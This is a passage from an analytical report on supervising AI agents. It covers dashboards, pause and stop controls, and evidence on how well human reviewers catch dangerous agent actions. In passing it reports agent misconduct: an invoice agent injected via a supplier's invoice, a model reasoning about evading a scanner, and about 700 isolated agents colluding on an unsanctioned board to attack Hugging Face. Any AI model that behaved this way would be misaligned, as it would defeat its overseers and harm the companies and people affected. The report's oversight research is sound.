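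| Clerk's question | Level | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | 1 | Task, current step, last completed action and its time |
| Why? | 2 | The invoice, instruction or rule behind the step, and the limits that apply |
| What will it do next? | 1 and 3 | Next planned actions and their expected results |
| How sure is that? | 3 | What the system has checked, what it couldn't check, what the agent has assumed |
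| Can I still stop it? | None | Time until the next irreversible action, and which controls still work |

Chen and colleagues want operators to make informed decisions about whether to intervene, but their model doesn't include how long operators have to do so. For an agent that acts within seconds, the time left may be the most useful fact on the screen. "Payment in progress" could mean that the money will leave in three minutes or that it has already left.

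Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues think a display may not always need all three of their own levels. An operator who is short of time might need only the proposed action and its predicted result. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the early experiments in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* and pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

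Chen and colleagues want operators to accept an agent's proposals when it is right and override them when it is wrong. If the display reveals that an agent is unreliable, they expect the operator to trust it less, and they would count that as a success. So if a company surveys its clerks after introducing a new screen and finds that they trust the agents more, it has learned little about whether the screen works.

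### What people do with more information

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of information. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made the preferred plan wrong.

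The simplest display gave only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The fullest also named what the agent was unsure about, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara's review gives the results:

| What participants saw | Accepted a correct recommendation | Rejected a wrong recommendation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
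| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons improved both kinds of decision. The statements about uncertainty made little difference when the agent was right, but they cut the miss rate from 33% to 19%. Neither workload nor response time increased. However, the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, so the participants had much more reason to stay alert than the clerk does when one action in 200 is harmful.

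Extra information can also make people worse at catching an agent's mistakes. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for hostile targets and answering messages. An agent suggested 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the suggestions accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. Those who also saw a reason, such as fog in the area, accepted 1.14. A third group, who saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it, accepted 2.65.

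Wright and colleagues attribute their result to ambiguity, because participants learned that a report was six hours old but had to work out for themselves whether it still mattered. In Mercado's experiment, the extra statement identified what was uncertain. This probably explains why Mercado's addition helped and Wright's didn't, although the experiments also differed in other ways. If the view of the invoice agent shows only "supplier record read at 09:10", the clerk has to work out whether the record is still current. She wouldn't have to if it showed "A colleague has changed this record since the agent read it."

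In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion. This result also supports showing the clerk facts from the accounts system before the agent's description of them.

People's opinion of a screen is a poor guide to how well they will work with it. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated another interface for unmanned vehicles. Operators performed better when the display included uncertainty, even though usability seemed to fall.

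### Watching without being able to act

The best overview of this research is *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, in which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments. They found that transparency had a promising effect on awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people judged an agent's proposals or supervised an agent they could override. They make no such claim for the six experiments in which people only watched. Workload was higher in two of the 17 experiments, in one case apparently because participants had more text to read.

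Of the studies in the review, three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear operators may be the closest to an accounts department that already has its own software. When the automation's activity appeared next to the pump or valve it affected, operators responded to problems faster, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. In another experiment, a single agent ran the whole plant and its activity appeared on separate displays. Operators gained no clear benefit from those displays and noticed fewer deviations than without them. The kind of automation also differed between the experiments, so the separate displays may not be the cause. Still, van de Merwe and colleagues advise designers to consider building such information into existing displays. The clerk should see that an agent is editing a supplier's record when she opens that record, as well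 as on a dashboard.

Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who weren't experts in the job, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) later tested experts. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, they asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance but not their workload. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites studies that found no benefit, or found that transparency biased people towards agreeing with the machine.

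All of these results come from vehicles, robots, air traffic and power plants, and the 2022 review covers experiments published up to January 2021, before today's language-model agents. In Mercado's experiment the recommendation could be wrong, but according to Bhaskara the information supporting it was always accurate. A language model generates its own reasons, which can be as wrong as its actions. The older experiments are therefore good evidence for showing accurate reasons and known gaps, but weak evidence for showing whatever explanation the agent produces.

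Interfaces for language-model agents have mostly added ways for a person to take part. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) mentions Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which builds approval and verification steps into the agent's work. This design fits the older research, where people benefited from seeing more when they could also act, but that doesn't establish that people catch more errors with Magentic-UI.

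### From all runs to one record

A single screen showing the answers to all five questions for every run would be unreadable, so the clerk needs an overview of all runs, a page for each run, and the raw record both are based on.

The overview should put first the run that will get worse soonest if the supervisor does nothing, even if other runs are in a higher risk tier. Suppose one agent has made a doubtful £480 payment that the bank can recall for another fifteen minutes, while a £4,200 payment waits for her approval. The larger payment is in a higher tier, but it can't go out without her approval, so the £480 payment should come first. To keep trivial deadlines from crowding out the rest, the overview can set a minimum amount at stake, such as £50, below which a run stays in its ordinary place however urgent it is.

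A run should also move up when it goes quiet. If an agent usually completes an action every minute and has completed none for twenty minutes, it may be waiting for a slow website or repeating a failed step. If the view has stopped receiving data about a run, it should display "no update since 10:21" instead of a green light, because an outdated status is worse than none.

Cheng and colleagues name five states that a view can show: initiation, execution, escalation, completion and termination. In an accounts department, the labels could be "starting", "working", "waiting for a person", "finished" and "stopped". Zhu and Cai argue that verification has to compare the observed state of the world with the goal, because a model's own assessment that it succeeded doesn't verify the result. An invoice run should therefore count as "finished" only when the bank confirms the payment and the accounts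 system lists the invoice as settled. Until then, the screen can show "agent has ended, payment unconfirmed".

When the clerk opens a run, she should find its goal, plan, progress, permissions, spending and held actions on one page. For the Harlow Packaging invoice, the page might look like this:

| Item | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pay this £4,200 invoice by 16 October if it is valid |
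| Plan | Check purchase order (done), change bank account (waiting), pay, mark as settled |
| Change of plan | Agent added "change bank account" on Tuesday at 09:14, after reading the invoice |
| Progress | Amount matches the purchase order. Accounts system lists the invoice as unpaid. |
| Permissions | May read records and draft replies. Payments to this supplier suspended. |
| Spending | Nothing paid to the supplier. 31p in model charges. |
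| Held action | Change of bank account, with the clerk since Tuesday at 09:15 |
| Not yet known | Whether the new account belongs to the supplier |
| Next irreversible action | None until the clerk decides |

The clerk most needs the line that shows the change of plan. Changing a bank account wasn't part of the original task, and the agent added that step just after reading text from outside the company. If the page showed only the current plan, the new step would look as if it had been there from the start.

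Spending includes the cost of running the model as well as payments to suppliers. If an invoice that normally costs 30p to process has already cost £6, the agent is probably repeating the same steps.

Chen and colleagues would also include the agent's past performance. This needs to be its performance on the same kind of work. If an agent has handled 98% of its invoices correctly, that is a poor guide to how it handles changes of bank details, which may make up one invoice in several hundred.

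The raw record sits beneath the run page and contains the instruction and permissions the agent started with, then every tool call, result, message, change of state and human decision. Cheng and colleagues print a sample from an email agent that shows why nobody should have to supervise from this record. Eight of the sample's 14 lines record how the system worked out whom to ask for approval, when, and by what route. The clerk would want only one line, "Email drafted, waiting for approval", but an investigator who wants to know why the request went to the wrong person would need all eight. Cheng and colleagues wrote the example to illustrate their framework and didn't test it on supervisors.

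### How summaries and stated reasons mislead

A language model is the obvious choice for condensing 14 lines into one, and it will usually do this well. But if it summarises each of the company's 2,100 daily actions and gets one in a hundred wrong, the clerk will read 21 false summaries a day, all as fluent as the correct ones.

Some of these errors are omissions, such as leaving out a recipient the agent secretly copied in. Others confuse an attempt with a result, as when "paid the supplier" describes a payment the bank later rejected. A summary can also repeat the agent's guess as a fact, as the bad approval request did with Harlow Packaging's new bank.

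An agent's stated reasoning is harder still to check. Even if the reason it gives is true, the text doesn't prove that this reason produced the action. The view should still show the reasoning, because it sometimes contains the only early sign of trouble, as it did when OpenAI's long-running model wrote that it was trying to get round a scanner. Alarming reasoning justifies a closer look, but supervisors shouldn't call off a check because the reasoning is reassuring.

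The results of an agent's checks are more useful than its stated confidence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists frequent misstatement of confidence among the known weaknesses of language models. "94% sure this invoice is valid" is therefore less informative than it looks. The clerk learns more from "purchase order matches, delivery not confirmed", which comes from two look-ups and shows her what to check.

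A program can write most of the summary without a language model. For example, it can produce "Paid £320 to Meadow Print, account on record since 2022, bank reference 88213" by filling a template with four facts from the accounts system and the bank. The agent needs to write free text only for what no system records, such as why it chose one of two possible purchase orders, and the screen can label that text as the agent's statement.

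Every line should also link to its evidence. In one of the experiments on AI advice, clickable sources helped people rely on the right answers. A supervisor has an even better source, because she can compare the agent's claim with the live system. For example, the link from "paid the supplier" should open the bank's entry for that payment. If it opens the top of a 400-line log instead, she will soon stop clicking. A link proves only that some record exists, so opening it should show the exact record next to the sentence. A line with no record should be marked "no record found".

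### Many agents at once

Suppose two agents each pay a £480 invoice for the same delivery. Both invoices look valid, and both payments go to an established account and fall under the £500 threshold, so neither agent's run page shows a problem. A page that lists payments by purchase order makes the double payment obvious.

Reid and colleagues devote their whole analysis to failures of this type, which arise from interactions between agents and which a company can't find by examining agents one at a time. They also warn that the need for oversight can exceed a person's ability to intervene, and that messages between agents can gradually change until people no longer understand them.

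The overview should group runs by what they have in common. Forty runs stalled by the same broken bank connection should take up one line. Runs that involve the same supplier, bank account, purchase order or sender should be one click apart, even if different agents handle them. The list can then grow more slowly than the number of agents, though this doesn't establish how many agents one person can supervise.

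The view should also show how agents are connected. If one agent started another, the clerk should be able to follow the chain back to a human instruction. She should see which agents can write to the same record, and how much of the shared £45,000 daily allowance for unapproved payments each has used. For messages, the view should show who wrote to whom, what the receiving agent did afterwards, and whether the two agents had any reason to communicate. An invoice agent that suddenly exchanges files with the payroll agent deserves attention even if every file looks harmless.

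Agents can interact extensively with one another, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*).

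With a separate window for each of the 1,200 agents, a supervisor would have seen the evidence split across 1,200 windows. The agents were connected through the board, so a chart of messages would have helped only if it covered the board. A chart built from the approved channels would have been empty. A company can't list every channel that agents might find, so the view should also draw on records of which files, addresses and shared folders each agent accesses. If several agents start to read and write in the same unexpected place, the overview should show that place.

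The company's view covers only its own systems. A supplier may use its own agent to answer the invoice agent's emails, and Reid and colleagues stress that a company loses direct control once the agents belong to different organisations. The clerk can see the messages exchanged, but she can't see the other agent's instructions or stop it. The screen should mark that agent as an outside party so that its messages don't look like a colleague's.

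### Pausing, stopping and undoing

A view is much less useful if the clerk can't act on it, and the four usual controls do different things.

| Control | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The gateway passes on no new actions, and the run keeps its place | Actions the bank or mail server has already accepted. Deadlines keep approaching. |
| Stop | Ends the run for good | Half-finished work, scheduled payments, and any other agents the run started |
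| Withdraw access | The agent's credentials no longer work | Data it has already copied, and sessions that stay open until they expire |
| Roll back | Restores earlier versions of records | Sent emails, money that has left, and whatever people did while the record was wrong |

Pausing is the least disruptive option and should be the easiest to reach, because even a slightly worried clerk should use it. A paused run's information still goes out of date, so the system should check its facts again before resuming, including anything the clerk did in the meantime. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* extends Chen and colleagues' model for a similar reason, which is that teamwork requires transparency in both directions.

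Stopping an agent partway can leave a worse mess than letting it finish. If the agent has opened a new supplier record but not yet copied over the credit limit, the clerk is left with a record that looks complete but has no credit limit. The stop button should therefore come with a list of what the run has started but not finished. The system must also keep the run's log and working files so that someone can find out what happened.

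If the clerk suspects theft, she should withdraw access to payments before anything else. A pause depends on the company's own gateway, but once the bank has cancelled a credential, it refuses the payment whatever the gateway does. If all the agents pay through one credential, withdrawing it makes every supplier wait. With a separate credential for each agent, she can cut off one and leave the others working. After withdrawing access, she should ask the bank about payments already on their way before she repairs the records.

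Rollback looks the most complete of the four and needs the most care. Restoring Monday's copy of the supplier database would remove the false account, but also every correction the clerk's colleagues made on Tuesday. It is safer to reverse the agent's own changes one at a time and to ask the clerk about any of those fields that someone has since edited.

Zhu and Cai count it as an error to treat an available takeover button as evidence of effective control, and the same applies to the other buttons. The screen should distinguish between a request and its result, because a button that turns grey when pressed shows only that the request was made. After the clerk presses "stop", the screen might show that the gateway closed at 10:42:07, that one email had already been sent, and that the bank has not yet confirmed that the credential is cancelled.

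### A screen for twelve invoice agents

The company's 300 daily invoices now go to twelve agents, each of which handles about 25. At 10:45 on a Wednesday, a narrow strip across the top of the clerk's screen shows that all twelve are connected and that the data is four seconds old. The agents have made £16,200 of unapproved payments so far, out of the £45,000 allowed. Two buttons sit at the right-hand end, "hold all payments" and "pause all agents". Below the strip are four lines:

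| Agents | What has happened | How long the clerk has |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | Each paid Meadow Print £480 for the same purchase order | Bank can recall the second payment until 11:00 |
| 3, 7 and 11 | Each asked to change a different supplier's bank details, all to the same new account | Requests on hold until Friday at noon |
| 9 | Opened one attachment 14 times. No completed action since 10:21. | Invoice due tomorrow |
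| Other six | Working. 14 payments wait for routine approval. | Earliest due date is Friday |

She opens the first line and sees the two payments side by side, with links to both invoices and the purchase order. One invoice came by email and the other through the supplier's website, and they have different numbers. The order was for a single delivery, so she asks the bank to recall the second payment. If she had opened only agent 8's page, she would have seen a plausible invoice, a matching order and a payment under the threshold.

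The second line concerns more money, but none of it can move until she decides. Harlow Packaging is one of the three suppliers. Each approval request showed an unfamiliar sender, which was some reason for suspicion, and together the three are close to proof. She refuses them all and searches the payment history for the account number, in case an employee entered it on another supplier's record before the agents were in use.

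The raw record for agent 9 shows the same error message 14 times. She stops the run and asks the supplier for a new copy of the invoice. The six remaining agents are working, so the view shows them on a single line, which she can expand.

How the screen behaves matters as much as its layout. The list shouldn't reorder itself while the supervisor's pointer is over it, or she may stop the wrong agent. If the data feed fails, the whole screen should turn grey and show the time of the last update. The gateway should then hold even small payments until the feed returns, because the company lets those run without approval on the assumption that somebody can see them in time to recall them.

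## How reviewers use these tools and how much they catch

The clerk recalled the second payment to Meadow Print in time because she read the top line of her screen, opened it and compared two invoices. A company can't assume that its own supervisors will do the same. Nearly all the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software developers, who approve computer commands rather than payments to suppliers. This evidence shows fairly clearly that developers approve most of what an agent asks for. How much harm they catch is less certain, and the largest experiment on that question comes from a company that sells an automated alternative.

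### How developers divide the work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers found four forms of oversight work. Developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task (a priori control), worked out a plan with it (co-planning), watched it run (real-time monitoring) and checked its output (post hoc review).

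Developers put a lot of effort into planning. They questioned the agent's drafts, split large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. One developer had learned not to let an agent work on a whole project unsupervised, because it would make an important design decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

Live monitoring was rare. Most participants never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did skimmed it. The researchers suggest that this was a result of the planning, because an agent with a small task finishes before there is much to watch. Watching also seems to have been of little use. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered when redirected partway, and so preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Another estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10%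 of the time but still sounded confident. Developers relied on cruder signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. A runtime view can flag such signs without anyone watching, as it did with agent 9's broken attachment.

### Four shortcuts in later review

Participants talked most about checking finished work. Agents produce a lot of code, developers understand it less well because they didn't write it, and each correction may change something else that needs checking again. Participants used four shortcuts to cope.

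One approach was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it then did. A developer who likes the plan can skip reviewing most of the work that followed, provided the agent kept to the plan. The Harlow Packaging run shows the risk, because the change of bank account was not in the original plan and the agent added it after reading the invoice.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is quicker than reading the code, but a test covers only what somebody thought to test, and several participants said the shortcut was only as good as the tests. Similarly, an accounts department that accepts an invoice because the amount matches the purchase order can miss a fraudulent bank account.

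A third habit was skimming the output, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram participants had asked the agent to draw. Skimming can reveal a missing file but is much less likely to reveal a small error in a file that looks right.

Finally, developers trusted the agent on work they didn't know enough to judge. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake. This is the most worrying shortcut, because developers check least when an independent check would be most useful.

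The researchers regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and participants checked work more carefully when more was at stake. One participant read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, but on separate teams. All were regular users, mostly at well-funded firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered, and they delegated fairly small tasks. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the division into four forms partly reflects their questions.

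Interviews also record what people say they do, which may differ from what they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study that found a gap between code reviewers' stated intentions and their behaviour. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the summer of 2026 and surveyed 115 practitioners, and found a similar mix of limits set in advance, live monitoring and later review. How closely people looked depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

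Infrequent monitoring may be specific to short coding tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which covers scientific settings, lists real-time monitoring and steering among three key oversight practices, along with auditing afterwards.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Usage records avoid the problem of self-reporting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

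Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions could come simply from turning off approval requests. A user who has to approve each action can object by refusing a request. Without those requests, she can object during the run only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if her attention stayed the same.

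This probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If it did, and sessions were otherwise alike, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when approving by hand and about 21% when approving automatically. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, so they may have differed from other users at the start.

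The reasons for interrupting provide a little more evidence about users' attention. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Claude classified these reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking them by hand. Some interruptions clearly corrected the agent, but an interruption rate of 9% is compatible with a miss rate of 10% or 90%, because nobody counted the turns that deserved an interruption.

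A falling intervention rate would be just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because they were watching less closely or because there was less to correct.

Records from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents, suggest that people supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

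### Approving more and commenting less

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring attention because it follows the same people over time. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged agents' proposed changes to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When the reviews were sorted into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced, and average comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

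Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Easier work is also an unlikely explanation, because the agents' changes didn't get smaller. Reviews also arrived later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to a growing backlog rather than longer reading.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that people look less carefully after many uneventful reviews. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But the number of comments depends on the faults a reviewer finds as well as the effort she makes, so better code would attract fewer comments even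 from someone who read every line. The agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and accept that they can't rule this out.

To measure a miss rate, somebody has to know which actions were harmful.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic reported an experiment on permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

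The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocks | Auto mode allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
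| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the model could block a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the model alone. If the tester could release whatever the model blocked, only the 137 commands that both rejected would have stayed blocked, or 13%. Real users might hesitate to release a command that a model had just called dangerous, so the true figure would probably be higher. Even so, letting a person release blocked commands could undo far more blocks than that person adds.

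The testers also caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. A company that estimated the risk of both failing by multiplying their miss rates would therefore have underestimated it here.

A detection rate of 13.6% is also just below the 16% that made an $8 review worthwhile in the earlier example, where one action in a thousand was harmful and stopping it saved $50,000. As an extra check behind the model, the tester would have saved about 28 cents per action. A click costs much less than $8, but a company still gains little by adding a hurried approval to a fairly good automated reviewer.

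### Fatigue and everything else

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits older research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a security warning as it is repeated and watch automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

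Each tester saw only one planted command, so the test didn't compare the same person when fresh and when tired. Testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster or clicking more readily. Anthropic's account doesn't say whether the vendor assigned the command's position at random. If the position wasn't random, fatigue may explain only part of the decline.

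Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Approval fatigue builds up with the number of requests, so it can't account for most of those misses. Even if fatigue explains the whole drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, fewer prompts might only bring a tired reviewer back to 17%, which would be an improvement but still a poor result.

Unclear prompts may be part of the reason. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, so the user learns little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt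 was uninformative, with some cases counted under both. A prompt for a command called "setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These reports show that some reviewers failed because the prompt lacked the information they needed, but the reports can't be used to calculate a miss rate because they leave out the occasions when somebody read the prompt and refused.

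People can do considerably better than 13.6%. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers caught between 45% and about 76% of harmful actions, depending on what the request showed them, but half of the requests were harmful. An accounts clerk would see clearer requests than the testers did, but far fewer harmful ones than the volunteers did. Neither result is a safe estimate for her, so the company will have to measure its own reviewers, which it can do with seeded tests.

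### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the winning product. It stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the classifier's extra computation, but it still benefits if customers let Claude Code run for hours without interruption. It also links auto mode to about 25% more finished code changes among business users who adopt it. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias. Anthropic's interest is more likely to affect which commands were tested and which results were announced.

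The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users. The code wasn't theirs, and deleting a folder in a test environment would have done little harm. Developers might read a prompt more carefully if it could delete their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. It is not known which effect was stronger.

The experiment also compares only misses. A reviewer who refused everything would block all 1,053 commands but be useless. Anthropic's March figures put the classifier's false-alarm rate at 0.4% of real tool calls, but the announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either side on the harmless prompts in these sessions. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, the kind for which a classifier has written rules. Real overreach can be subtler, and the classifier missed 17% of the 52 real overreaching actions in Anthropic's March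 test.

None of this seems enough to close a gap of 75 percentage points. If the testers had caught twice as many commands, they would still have missed nearly three quarters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that auto mode beats people who click through routine coding prompts. It doesn't show how auto mode would compare with a person who handles a few requests a day, sees the relevant facts and has to call a supplier before answering, because nobody in the experiment worked that way.

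Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated its evaluation of auto mode. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer who comments on AI, accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't work, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent verification of Anthropic's separate claims about planted instructions. His example is a malicious software package whose manual includes an instruction to download a file before running the tests. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following that instruction, because doing so looks like part of the job. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

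According to a summary in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an independent stress test with ambiguous permissions found that auto mode's overall miss rate stayed high, partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits within the project, which the classifier never reviews. These results differ from Anthropic's partly because Anthropic measures how well the classifier judges the actions it receives, whereas the stress test also counts harmful actions that never reach it, which matter too for a company that relies on the tool.

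### What 97% approval means

Anthropic reports in its announcement that users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use, and suggests that many of them approve by reflex. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 0.5% of requests were harmful, as in the invented figures at the start, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all requests, which is more than these users approve. When most requests are safe, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful.

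Users seldom refuse a command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently do read and object to some things. However, rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to ask for a better one, and a plan contains many more points to disagree with than a command that lists a folder's contents. The difference suggests that people will engage with decisions about the direction of the work. It doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step within a plan, and the Microsoft interviews suggest that people may not look at the steps because they have already approved the plan.

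Users' settings are stronger evidence of impatience. Anthropic found that 62% of users had run Claude Code in the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode. Anyone arguing for keeping manual approval has to consider that, for many of these users, the practical alternative to an automated reviewer is no review.

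Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

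These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. If the systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, then at Anthropic's rates, 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions but be slightly more dangerous overall. If the flagging rates were reversed, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the published one.

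Users also chose their own mode in those months. If many switch to manual approval for work on live systems, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual sessions have more chances for serious damage and would have the worse record even if people checked actions as accurately as the model. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence.

### Fewer approvals, or better ones

Anthropic argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The argument against approving every action has good support, but the alternative relies on people noticing when to intervene, and the usage study didn't measure whether they do. Anthropic also warns that its findings come mostly from software work, which is unusually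 easy to supervise, and may not hold elsewhere.

Amazon Security vice-president Eric Brandwine goes further. In Lyons (2026), *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, he says that "humans are not terribly consistent". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* gives two of his reasons: alarm fatigue, where people lose attention after too many warnings, and normalisation of deviance, where people break a rule, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes ordinary practice. According to The Executive Brief's *Amazon Security’s Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail*, he would replace repeated approvals with "accountability end to end", backed by permissions and feedback that keep agents within limits. These are a security engineer's judgements from an interview, but the experiment with the testers supports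 what he says about repetition.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) still tells customers to pause for a person's decision, but only where human judgement changes the outcome. It warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals and that sending none puts no limit on the agent's autonomy. Anthropic makes a similar exception for high-stakes infrastructure.

Hardly anyone in this dispute defends routine approval of every step, and the companies that want fewer approvals make an exception when the stakes are high. It is still unclear whether people review those high-stakes cases well. The advice to review high-stakes changes by hand assumes that people concentrate better when more depends on the answer. The interviews give this some support, since developers said they read more closely when other systems relied on their code, but no experiment described here has tested the assumption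 by varying the stakes.

For the invoice agent, the evidence supports a small hold tier and automatic review of most other actions. It also gives a reason to distrust a hold that consists only of a button, because a clerk who approves a new bank account when the screen looks in order is doing much the same task as the testers.

### Automation bias and forced pauses

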